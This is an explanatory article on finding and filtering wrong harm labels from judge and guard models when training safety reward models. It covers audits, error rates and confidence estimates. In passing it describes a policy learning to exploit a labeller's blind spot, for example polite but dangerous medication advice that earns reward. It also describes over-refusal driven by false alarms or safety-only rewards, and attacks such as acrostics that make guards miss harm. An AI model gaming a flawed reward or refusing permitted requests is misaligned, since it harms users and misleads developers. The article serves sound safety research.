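# Filtering Noisy Harm Labels for Reward Models in Safety Fine-Tuning

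## How harm labels become training signals, and how they go wrong

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to handle dangerous requests without causing harm and still answer ordinary ones. To do this, they need to know which of the model's responses are harmful, but there are far too many for people to read. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes short training runs that each produced 76,800 responses. Developers therefore use another model to label most of them. A harm label marks a response to a given prompt as harmful (1) or safe (0). Some of these labels are wrong, and statisticians call such errors noise whether or not they are random. Filtering means finding the labels that are probably wrong and deciding what to do with them before they affect the rest of training.

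An automatic labeller is usually either a general language model working from written instructions (a "judge") or a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Some teams combine several labellers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, takes the majority verdict of three guard models because each makes its own errors on long role-play prompts. Guard models are also trained on noisy labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model trained on more than 1.19 million examples, many of them labelled by a vote among older Qwen models, and acknowledges that noise remained in the data after the vote.

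### From a label to a changed model

Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed blood thinner before dental work, and the chatbot politely replies that two weeks without it will be fine and there is no need to ring a doctor. The response is harmful, but it contains no alarming words, and the labeller marks it safe.

The label then goes to a reward model, which learns from labels to score responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the average of a loss $\ell(r_\theta(x), r)$, where $x$ is the prompt with its response, $r$ the label and $r_\theta(x)$ the model's score. With harm labels, the score can be an estimated probability of harm, and the reward is then one minus that probability. The blood-thinner response has a label of 0, so training lowers its estimated harm and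 raises its reward, and it shifts the scores of similar responses in the same direction.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being fine-tuned) generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The labeller plays no part at this stage, so if the reward model has learned to treat casual advice about stopping medication as safe, the policy earns reward for giving it.

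Many pipelines use labels on pairs instead. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had a language model score two responses to the same prompt on five safety rules, chosen for each pair from a pool of 100. The response with the higher average became the "preferred" one. Their reward model learned these preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is

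$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(A) - r_\theta(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters here, so a pair label does not show where the threshold for harm lies. Both responses may be harmful, and the less harmful one is still preferred. A pair label goes wrong when the labeller misjudges one response relative to the other. Being equally lenient towards both does not change the pair label, though the same leniency could make the labels wrong if each response were labelled separately.

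A team can also leave out the reward model and use the verdict itself as the reward. Lee and colleagues did this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm $p$, and gave each response to a harmful prompt a reward of $1 - p$. In one of the experiments in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a response earned 1 if the guard model rated both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Labels used to train a reward model form a fixed dataset, which a team can inspect and correct before training starts, and a reward model that learns from many similar texts will average out some isolated errors. With a direct reward, the labeller classifies new text at every step, so the team has no dataset to clean in advance, and each error goes straight into the reward used to train the policy.

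### Misses, false alarms and a running example

A miss is a harmful response that the labeller marks safe, and a false alarm is a safe response that the labeller marks harmful. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that are misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that are false alarms.

In a fictional set of 10,000 responses, 3,000 are harmful. The labeller misses 10% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

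| | Labelled safe | Labelled harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Truly harmful | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,950 | 3,050 | 10,000 |

In total, 650 labels are wrong, an error rate of 6.5%. A team that has only the labels will care more about the error rate for each label (the columns) than for each true class (the rows). Of the 6,950 "safe" labels, 300 are wrong, or 4.3%. Of the 3,050 "harmful" labels, 350 are wrong, or 11.5%. The labeller errs on harmful responses at twice the rate it does on safe ones, but a "harmful" label is still less trustworthy than a "safe" one because safe responses are more common.

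Dividing each row by its total gives the transition matrix, the table of probabilities that each true class receives each observed label:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is for safe responses and the bottom row for harmful ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) uses this layout, with $T_{i,j}$ as the probability of observing label $j$ when the true class is $i$. Some papers swap the indices, including *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), so a formula copied without checking the definition may have its indices reversed.

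### Random, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Random noise flips every label with the same probability. For example, a bug in the script that reads the labeller's answers might flip one verdict in fifty, whether the text is a cake recipe or a bomb recipe. The noise transition matrix then has 0.98 in both diagonal entries and 0.02 in the other two. A labeller that reads the text will rarely make errors this evenly across texts.

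Under class-dependent noise, the error rate depends only on the text's true class. The running example has this kind of noise, and its two error rates describe the noise completely. These rates must add up to less than 1, a condition that *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) sets out for the two-class case. If they added up to exactly 1, harmful and safe responses would be equally likely to get a "harmful" label, and the label would carry no information.

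Some judges lean towards "safe" when in doubt. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with human annotators on 200 responses, half of which the judge had labelled harmful and half safe. They disagreed on 14, and 13 of those were harmful responses that the judge had labelled safe. The paper had used the same judge to build its cleaned training data. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, reports that three of its judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses (for one of them, Fanar, by as much as twenty to one). Another of its judges erred mostly in the opposite direction, so a team has to find out which way its own labeller leans.

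Instance-dependent noise also varies with the text itself. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A model with an average miss rate of 10% could therefore miss 2% of violent threats and 40% of ruinous investment advice. The transition matrix becomes a function $T(x)$ of the text. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that this makes the problem much harder, because we have to estimate functions over every possible input instead of a few constants. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each text its own pair of error rates, $\mu(x)$ and $\nu(x)$. Their label 1 marks a good response, so in harm terms $\mu$ is the chance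 of a false alarm and $\nu$ is the chance of a miss.

The noise in harm labels is almost certainly instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of a wrong label varies from text to text. Researchers still usually assume class-dependent noise, with one error rate for each true label, because two numbers are much easier to estimate than two functions of the text. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* cites evidence that this assumption can work even when the noise does vary between texts. It is a reasonable first approximation for harm labels, provided that nobody assumes the average error rate holds for medical or financial advice.

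### Errors and disagreements

So far every response has had a true label, but real responses may not always have one. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of them. If each response had a true label, exactly one model would be wrong in every conflict, and the average error rate in a pair would be at least 5–10%. But if some responses have no true label, some of those conflicts may not be errors.

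The same paper separates three sources of conflict, and each calls for a different response.

- Operational failure means that the annotator misunderstood or botched the task. In a dataset of human ratings, some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something vile, although their job was to rate the chatbot's reply. This is plain error, and quality control can reduce it.
- Policy ambiguity means that the written rules leave the case open. Some raters thought that a chatbot which changed the subject, without refusing or correcting the user, had not done enough. The rules did not settle the point, so someone has to rewrite them.
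- Value pluralism means that people understand the case and still differ about harm. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot that replied cheerfully to a user's remark about a lynching tree. Of 104 raters, 35 called the exchange safe and 61 unsafe, with the rest unsure. Among Black raters 70% called it unsafe, among White raters 36%.

Relabelling helps with the first of these sources, but with the other two, another label only reflects the same disagreement. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* addresses this by adding a third class, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force.

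Much of the measured noise in a dataset can be disagreement rather than error. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 47.77% in SHP, a large collection of human preferences. Careless mistakes are unlikely to account for nearly half of a dataset. When Lee and colleagues asked two people to label 200 responses under shared guidelines, the pair's Cohen's kappa was only 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A "true" label is therefore the one that a particular policy, carefully applied, would produce, and where the policy gives no answer, no label can be counted as an error.

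### Why ordinary training learns the errors

Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that the label on text $x$ is wrong, $y^*$ the true label and $p$ the reward model's estimated probability of harm. The observed label equals $y^*$ with probability $1-\rho(x)$ and $1-y^*$ otherwise, so the expected loss on this text is

$$(1-\rho(x))\,\ell(p, y^*) + \rho(x)\,\ell(p, 1-y^*).$$

Pan and colleagues prove the general form of this decomposition. Ordinary training minimises the sum of both terms, and the second term gets smaller as the model's prediction moves closer to the wrong label.

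We can calculate this distortion for binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two classes. For a harmful response, the expected loss is $-(1-\rho)\ln p - \rho\ln(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the miss rate and $p$ is the model's score. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 1-\rho$. With the running example's miss rate of 10%, the loss is lowest when a plainly harmful response scores 0.90. A model that correctly gives it 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for a score of 0.90, so training pushes the correct score down.

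If the noise depends only on the true class, a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly gives plainly safe responses a harm score of 0.05 and plainly harmful ones 0.90. A response whose true probability of harm is $q$ gets $0.85q + 0.05$. This narrows the range of scores but preserves their order, so the policy still gets a higher reward for safer responses.

Two things spoil this. One is clustering. Suppose that 200 of the 3,000 harmful responses give bad medical advice and that the labeller misses 140 of them, with the other 160 misses spread over the remaining 2,800. The overall miss rate is still 10%. On medical advice, however, $\rho$ is 0.7 and the best score for a harmful response is 0.30, on the safe side of the line. More data of the same kind will not help, because the wrong label is the majority label there. (If $\rho(x)$ were known, a team could correct the loss for it.)

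The other is memorisation. For most texts, the model gets a single label, 0 or 1, rather than, say, nine "harmful" labels and one "safe" label. A large reward model can lower its training loss by fitting many of the 650 wrong labels one by one. It may then repeat the errors on similar texts, even where the errors are scattered and a less flexible model would have averaged them out.

### What each kind of error teaches the policy

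The algorithm that Lee and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples eight responses to each prompt and favours those whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose the eight answers to the blood-thinner question are given a reward of 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful". Five give dangerous advice and get 0. Two send the user to a doctor and get 1. One gives dangerous advice in the polite style that the reward model has learned to pass, and also gets 1. The average is 0.375, so the polite dangerous answer is favoured as much as the two good ones, with each scoring 0.625 above the average. The miss therefore trains the policy to treat a certain kind of harm as acceptable, and over many steps the policy can come to exploit it. If the other seven answers had all been safe, every reward would have been equal and the miss would not have affected training.

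False alarms have the opposite effect. If the reward model has learned to flag correct answers about the maximum dose of a common painkiller, it scores vague replies above useful ones, and the policy drifts towards over-refusal, which means refusing requests it could answer safely. The error is also hard to detect, because once the policy stops giving such answers, there are few chances to discover that they were fine.

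A refusal is nearly always safe, so a reward that measures only safety will favour refusals even if every label is correct. Over-refusal alone therefore does not prove that the labels contain false alarms. On an offline test set, Jev flagged no benign response as harmful with high confidence. But when Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Jev's probabilities, its refusals of safe but alarming-sounding prompts rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a larger increase, from 12.9% to 96.6% on its test set, when the guard model's verdict was the only reward. A reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the rate down to 5.3%. Most prompts in that test set were harmful, so many of the refusals were defensible.

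## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

In the running example we simply stated the error rates: 10% for misses and 5% for false alarms. A team with real data has to estimate them, and for that it needs some labels it can trust. It usually gets these from an audit, in which people judge a sample of the responses afresh and the team compares their verdicts with the labeller's. The checked labels then form a clean set, which is small but reliable enough to serve as the reference in later steps. (Some methods estimate error rates from the noisy labels alone, but they rely on assumptions in place of human checking.)

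### Designing the audit

An audit starts with a written definition of harm, because which labels are wrong depends on the definition. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes labels in PKU-SafeRLHF that flipped under a stricter policy. Most were for borderline responses that gave potentially dangerous facts in a neutral tone. Only the stricter policy counted giving those facts as help.

The definition should also settle borderline cases in advance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test of guard models, counts a faithful translation of harmful text as harmful unless the response clearly frames it as criticism or analysis. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote would not run. A team that cares only about practical damage might count that response as harmless.

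The team then samples separately from the "safe" and the "harmful" labels, since misses occur only among the "safe" labels and false alarms only among the "harmful" ones. It should also sample separately within harm categories. Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 responses in the running example are about medicine, including the 200 harmful ones, of which the labeller misses 140. A simple random sample of 400 responses would contain about 24 medical responses, including only five or six of the misses, which is too few to reveal the problem.

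Several people should label each sampled response without seeing the original label, which might sway them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the two annotators saw only the prompt and the response, and did not know which model had written it. Yang and colleagues' three experts compared their labels only after each had finished, then consulted the policy as they discussed their disagreements.

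Some conflicts will remain, and it is better to record them as disputed than to force a verdict. Yang and colleagues ended with 465 disputed labels out of 37,660, and 365 of those came from two kinds of attack, both using encoded text. The share can be far larger when a team picks hard cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters label 240 responses and kept only 132 after excluding the ambiguous ones. A team should report how many responses it excluded, because its error rates do not cover them.

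### How many labels to check

Suppose the team in the running example suspects that medicine is difficult and samples the medical "safe" labels separately. It finds the following errors.

| Group of labels | Labels in group | Checked | Wrong | Share wrong (95% interval) | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", medical | 520 | 100 | 27 | 27% (19–36%) | 140 |
| "Safe", all other | 6,430 | 400 | 8 | 2% (1.0–3.9%) | 129 |
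| "Harmful" | 3,050 | 400 | 46 | 11.5% (8.7–15.0%) | 351 |

Eight errors among 400 labels give 2%, but another 400 labels from the same group would probably have given a slightly different number. The intervals in the table allow for this. They are Wilson intervals, which for an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ checked labels run between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

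With $\hat p = 0.02$ and $n = 400$, the Wilson interval is 1.0% to 3.9%, which contains the true share in this group (160 out of 6,430, or 2.5%). The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly when errors are rare. If an audit finds no errors, that formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the audit had proved that every label was correct. The Wilson interval for no errors among 100 labels goes up to 3.7%, which would allow about 257 misses across all 6,950 "safe" labels.

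To halve the width of an interval, a team has to check roughly four times as many labels. With 32 errors among 1,600 labels, the estimated error rate is still 2%, but the interval shrinks to 1.4–2.8%. The 1,200 extra checks are worth doing only if the team would act differently at an error rate of 1% than at 4%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not account for reviewers' mistakes, which matter most when the labeller makes few mistakes. Reviewers who wrongly call 1% of safe responses harmful would report about four errors in 400 correct "safe" labels, and this audit found only eight. It is therefore worth having someone recheck every response on which the reviewers and the labeller disagree.

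### Turning the shares into miss and false-alarm rates

The audit gives the share of wrong labels within each group of labels. To get the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, we have to regroup the responses by their true class. The table puts the misses at 140 + 129 = 269 and the false alarms at 351. The other 2,699 "harmful" labels are correct, so there are about 2,968 harmful responses in all, and the miss rate is 269/2,968, or 9.1%. The remaining 7,032 responses are safe, which makes the false-alarm rate 351/7,032, or 5.0%. In general, if $a$ is the share of wrong labels among $N_s$ "safe" labels and $b$ the share among $N_h$ "harmful" ones,

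$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{aN_s}{aN_s + (1-b)N_h}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{bN_h}{bN_h + (1-a)N_s}.$$

The estimated miss rate is close to the true 10%, but the audit's uncertainty carries over to it. Varying the non-medical share across its interval, with everything else fixed, changes the estimate from about 7% to 13%.

Here $a$ has to be a weighted average, because the team deliberately oversampled medical labels when it checked 500 "safe" labels. It found 35 errors, or 7%. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's real size gives 269/6,950, or 3.9%.

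Calculating a judge's miss rate (the share of harmful responses it labels safe) from a published audit requires knowing what share of all responses it labels safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's "safe" labels and 100 of its "unsafe" labels, and found that 13 of the "safe" labels and 1 of the "unsafe" labels were wrong. The sample therefore contained 112 harmful responses, and the judge missed 13 of them (12%). This equals the judge's overall miss rate only if it labels half of all responses safe. With the same error rates for each label, the miss rate would be 54% if the judge labelled 90% of responses safe, and 1.4% if it labelled 10% safe.

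Miss and false-alarm rates are worth calculating because, unlike the shares of "harmful" and "harmless" labels that are wrong, they do not depend on how common harm is. Suppose training works and only 3% of the policy's new responses are harmful. If the labeller still has the same 10% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate, it will correctly flag 270 responses in 10,000 and wrongly flag 485. The share of its "harmful" labels that are wrong rises from 11.5% to 64%, although the labeller has not changed.

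A team that knows both rates can also estimate how many responses are really harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With $o$ for the observed share of "harmful" labels, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the true share is

$$h = \frac{o - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

In the running example this gives (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.30, which is the true rate. When harm is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate $f$. In the case with 3% harmful responses, a team that set $f$ to 6% when it was 5% would estimate that only 1.8% are harmful.

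The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates still hold for the new responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can reuse these rates for another model's outputs only if they stay stable. Checking more labels from the old data does not test this assumption. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 checked responses per model were too few for a precise correction, and notes that a larger sample would narrow the interval but leave the assumption untested.

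Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge which accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are good. A labeller that called every response safe would be 97% accurate on the data with 3% harm, but would miss every harmful response.

### How labellers do against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, looked at what happens to judges when people attack the model they are judging. It took 100 harmful requests, put them to four open-weight models, either directly or using automated attacks, and ran an automatic judge called StrongREJECT over the responses. People then labelled 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%, even though they counted partial compliance as harm. (The paper prints 78% next to this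 number by mistake.)

The study then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model that wrote the response, and the category of harm. On answers to direct requests, one judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for "harmful" did not make the judges reliable. For JailJudge on the Llama responses, the chance that a harmful response scored above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

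These error rates are bad, but they don't measure how a labeller performs on ordinary data. StrongREJECT had already labelled every response in the study harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the plain refusals that any judge gets right were mostly absent. The study also tests false alarms much better than misses, because nobody checked the responses that StrongREJECT had labelled safe. It is good evidence that a judge's error rates can vary greatly between sources of responses.

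Even the style of writing can change a labeller's error rate. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten responses the same labels as the originals, but the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, or 12 more misses among the 50 harmful responses. Llama Guard's miss rate hardly changed, so the effect varies between labellers. A team whose policy starts to write differently during training has to audit its labeller again on the new text.

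Other studies report better results on easier samples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human labels on 82.0% of responses and GPT-4o-mini on 93.0%, so a newer model does not necessarily fit a team's definition of harm better. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a single human annotator reached a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses. But *Beyond Attack Success Rate* deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, and GPT-4o matched the human label on only 103 of 132. We cannot rank the judges from these numbers because each study used a different mix of easy and hard cases.

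Yang and colleagues ran seven guard models through the same test. No model both caught the largest number of harmful responses and raised the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more harm when attackers used acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out the harmful content. The test's reference labels are less reliable than those from a fully human audit, because other language models produced most of them and experts checked only a sample.

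### What agreement between judges can show

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, from May 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret agreement among several judges when they are used in place of expensive human audits. Six language models judged 300 English responses from a group covering regulated advice and automated decisions, and 56 from a group covering violence and other overt harm. The study had no human labels to compare with their judgments.

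On whether a response was safe, pairs of judges agreed 73.77% of the time in the advice group and 91.95% in the violence group. The first figure sounds tolerable until we allow for chance. Krippendorff's alpha does this by comparing the observed agreement $A_o$ with the agreement $A_e$ that the judges would reach by chance, given how often they use each label:

$$\alpha = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

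Alpha was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice. By back-calculation, chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on violence and 75% on advice, so the judges agreed on advice slightly less often than chance would predict. Much of the disagreement on advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it. It may have been applying a different policy rather than making errors.

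Disagreement between judges sets a lower limit on their average error rate, as it did for the five models that labelled responses about drugs and weapons. If every response has one correct label, 26% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 13%, but it does not show which judges are wrong.

Agreement sets no upper limit on how often the labels are wrong, because judges can make the same mistakes. GPT-4o-mini gave every response in the advice group the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, but a faulty judge that always gave the same answer would also be perfectly consistent.

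*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels to show directly that its judges shared mistakes. On some of the harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have dropped on those responses.

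Agreement between models is still useful for deciding which responses people should check. Yang and colleagues had experts check 20% of the responses on which three models agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those on which all three differed. A team that samples at different rates like this has to weight the groups as before. It should always include some unanimous cases, because mistakes that all its judges share can only be found there.

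### When "safer" is read as "safe"

Some harm labels are wrong because a team converted "safer of the two" in a dataset of response pairs to "safe." The original label can be correct even when both responses are harmful. For example, if someone asks how to pick a lock to burgle a house, the safer response may simply be the one with worse instructions.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how often this would happen in two widely used datasets. It had GPT-4o-mini judge each response separately, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe.

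| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Preferred response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

The figures in the table are consistent with one another, and they let us calculate the minimum share of pairs in which both responses were unsafe or both were safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs and the rejected one was safe in only 2.1%, so both were unsafe in at least 80.1%. In those pairs, the annotators had picked the less harmful of two harmful responses, as their instructions required. By the same subtraction, both responses were safe in at least 80.6% of pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, where "rejected" often means less helpful. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a senator's home address,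 and the rejected response is the refusal. Treating all rejected responses in HH-RLHF as harmful would therefore mislabel most of them.

The 16.0% and 8.0% are therefore not the shares of correct labels in these datasets. Most of the discarded pairs may have been ranked correctly for their original purpose, and they were discarded only because they did not contain one safe and one unsafe response.

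All of these percentages come from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and the human audit of that judge used responses to safety benchmarks, not responses from these two datasets. The judge's errors could shift the numbers, but probably not the conclusion about PKU-SafeRLHF. For fewer than half of the preferred responses to be unsafe, at least 39% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts on them would have to be wrong, and the audit found that only 1 in 100 such verdicts were. The pairs that survived the filter are more doubtful because they depend on the judge's "safe" verdicts, of which 13 in 100 were wrong in the audit. Some of the preferred responses in the cleaned dataset are therefore probably still harmful.

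*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) had already reported toxic responses among the preferred ones in human preference data, and the problem persists with expert annotators. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,804 preferences from clinicians, who separately rated each answer's safety. Depending on the safety criterion, the preferred answer scored no higher than the other one in 39.0–46.0% of comparisons. Some of those were ties, which are harmless for ranking, but in a tie the preference still carries no information about safety on that criterion.

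A team that needs harm labels should use a judgement of each response by itself. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides a separate safe-or-unsafe label for every response alongside the ranking. HH-RLHF has only the ranking, so a team has to label the responses from scratch and then audit those labels like any others.

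## Estimating whether an individual label is correct

After an audit, a team knows roughly how many of its labels are wrong, but it can identify only the wrong ones that somebody checked. To filter the rest, it needs a confidence for each label, an estimate of the probability that the label is correct. Suppose the team in the running example uses these confidences to sort its 10,000 labels into three groups.

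| Confidence | Labels | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Middle | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| Low | 500 | 190 | 38% |
| All | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% |

The error rate in the low-confidence group is 19 times that in the high-confidence group, so the sorting is useful. Even so, most of the low-confidence labels (310 of 500) are correct, and the high-confidence group contains 160 wrong labels.

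The cheapest estimates come from the labeller itself. (Other methods look for labels that clash with those of similar texts, or that a model is slow to learn in training.)

### Confidence from the labeller's own answer

A guard model gives its verdict as a word. To choose that word, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, took the logits of the two verdict tokens, ignored the others, and turned them into a probability:

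$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

If the labeller's logits are 3.0 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for "safe", the probability of harm is 0.90, so the label is "harmful" with a confidence of 0.90. For a "safe" label, the confidence is one minus the probability of harm. This method requires no extra runs of the labeller because it produces the logits anyway, but the provider of a commercial model may not reveal them.

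Token probabilities tend to be too high, and they can become useless if the labeller writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning guard whose probabilities were 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. Presumably the written reasoning had already settled the verdict, so the probability of the verdict token no longer showed how uncertain the label was.

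A team can also ask the model to state its confidence in its reply. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does this by showing a model a question with its answer and asking for the probability that the answer is correct. This method takes one short extra call and works with any model. Its main weakness is that the stated probability is often similar for right and wrong verdicts.

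Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, tested labels less directly. They included a text and its existing label among the worked examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. The model could copy the label from the prompt, so a failure to copy it suggests that the label is implausible. On tweets labelled for emotion, larger models such as Llama-3 70B copied the real labels far more often than random ones, while smaller models tended to copy both. Most of the tests were on emotions and moral judgements, so the method may work less well on harm labels. The comparison with random labels is still useful for testing any estimator, because an estimator's confidence should fall when the labels are scrambled.

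### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A team can estimate its confidence in a label by running the labeller several times with some randomness and taking the share of runs that return the most common verdict. If nine out of ten runs return "safe", the confidence is 0.9. This takes one call per run for every label. With five runs and two possible verdicts, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so many labels will tie.

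Repetition reveals hesitation but not a settled mistake, a limit that *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes for language models in general.

Rephrasing the text is a harder test. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores change when a text is paraphrased, and that training a guard to be consistent, using no human labels, also improved its calibration. During training, *UniGuard* (2026) presents the same case in several formats and pulls the guard's confidence on each one towards the average probability it gives the right label across the others.

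Translation can also help estimate whether a label is correct. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same safety verdict in 80% of comparisons across six languages when judging regulated advice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87%. The other four judges reached 98% or more, partly because some of them called nearly every response safe.

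For labels on pairs, the obvious rephrasing is to swap the order of the two responses. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the probability that the judge prefers response A over both orders. If that probability is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, and most of the apparent certainty came from a preference for whichever response is first. This takes two judge calls per pair.

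Another form of repetition uses simulated annotators. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) gave a judge up to five different prompts, each with a few examples of human preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The prompts stand in for people with different views, so an even split suggests that people would also disagree about the case.

A team can also ask different labellers and use the share that agree with the label as the estimate. Each extra labeller adds one call per text. This works better than asking one labeller repeatedly if the labellers' errors are independent. Suppose three labellers each mislabel 10% of texts. If their errors were independent, 0.14% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. If they all mislabelled the same 2% of texts, but their other errors were independent and each still mislabelled 10% overall, 2.6% of unanimous verdicts would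 be wrong, about 19 times as many.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found a flaw of this kind in several guards. They paired each of 250 safe responses with both a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The verdicts should have stayed almost the same because the responses did not change, but with the unsafe prompts the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. A vote among these three could therefore produce confident false alarms on safe responses to unsafe prompts. Verdicts from ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses, hardly changed.

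### A separate model that predicts correctness

With a clean set, a team can train a small model to predict which labels are correct. It marks each checked label 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then fits, for example, a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{label correct}) = \sigma(b + w_1 c + w_2 a + w_3 m).$$

In this formula, $c$ is the token probability, $a$ is the share of other labellers that agree, and $m$ is 1 for medical responses and 0 for all others. Training finds the weights that best predict the human checks. If the labeller is overconfident about medicine, $w_3$ will be negative, and the model will lower the confidence of every medical label. Unlike agreement among labellers, this model can reveal a mistake they all share, if people have checked enough examples of it.

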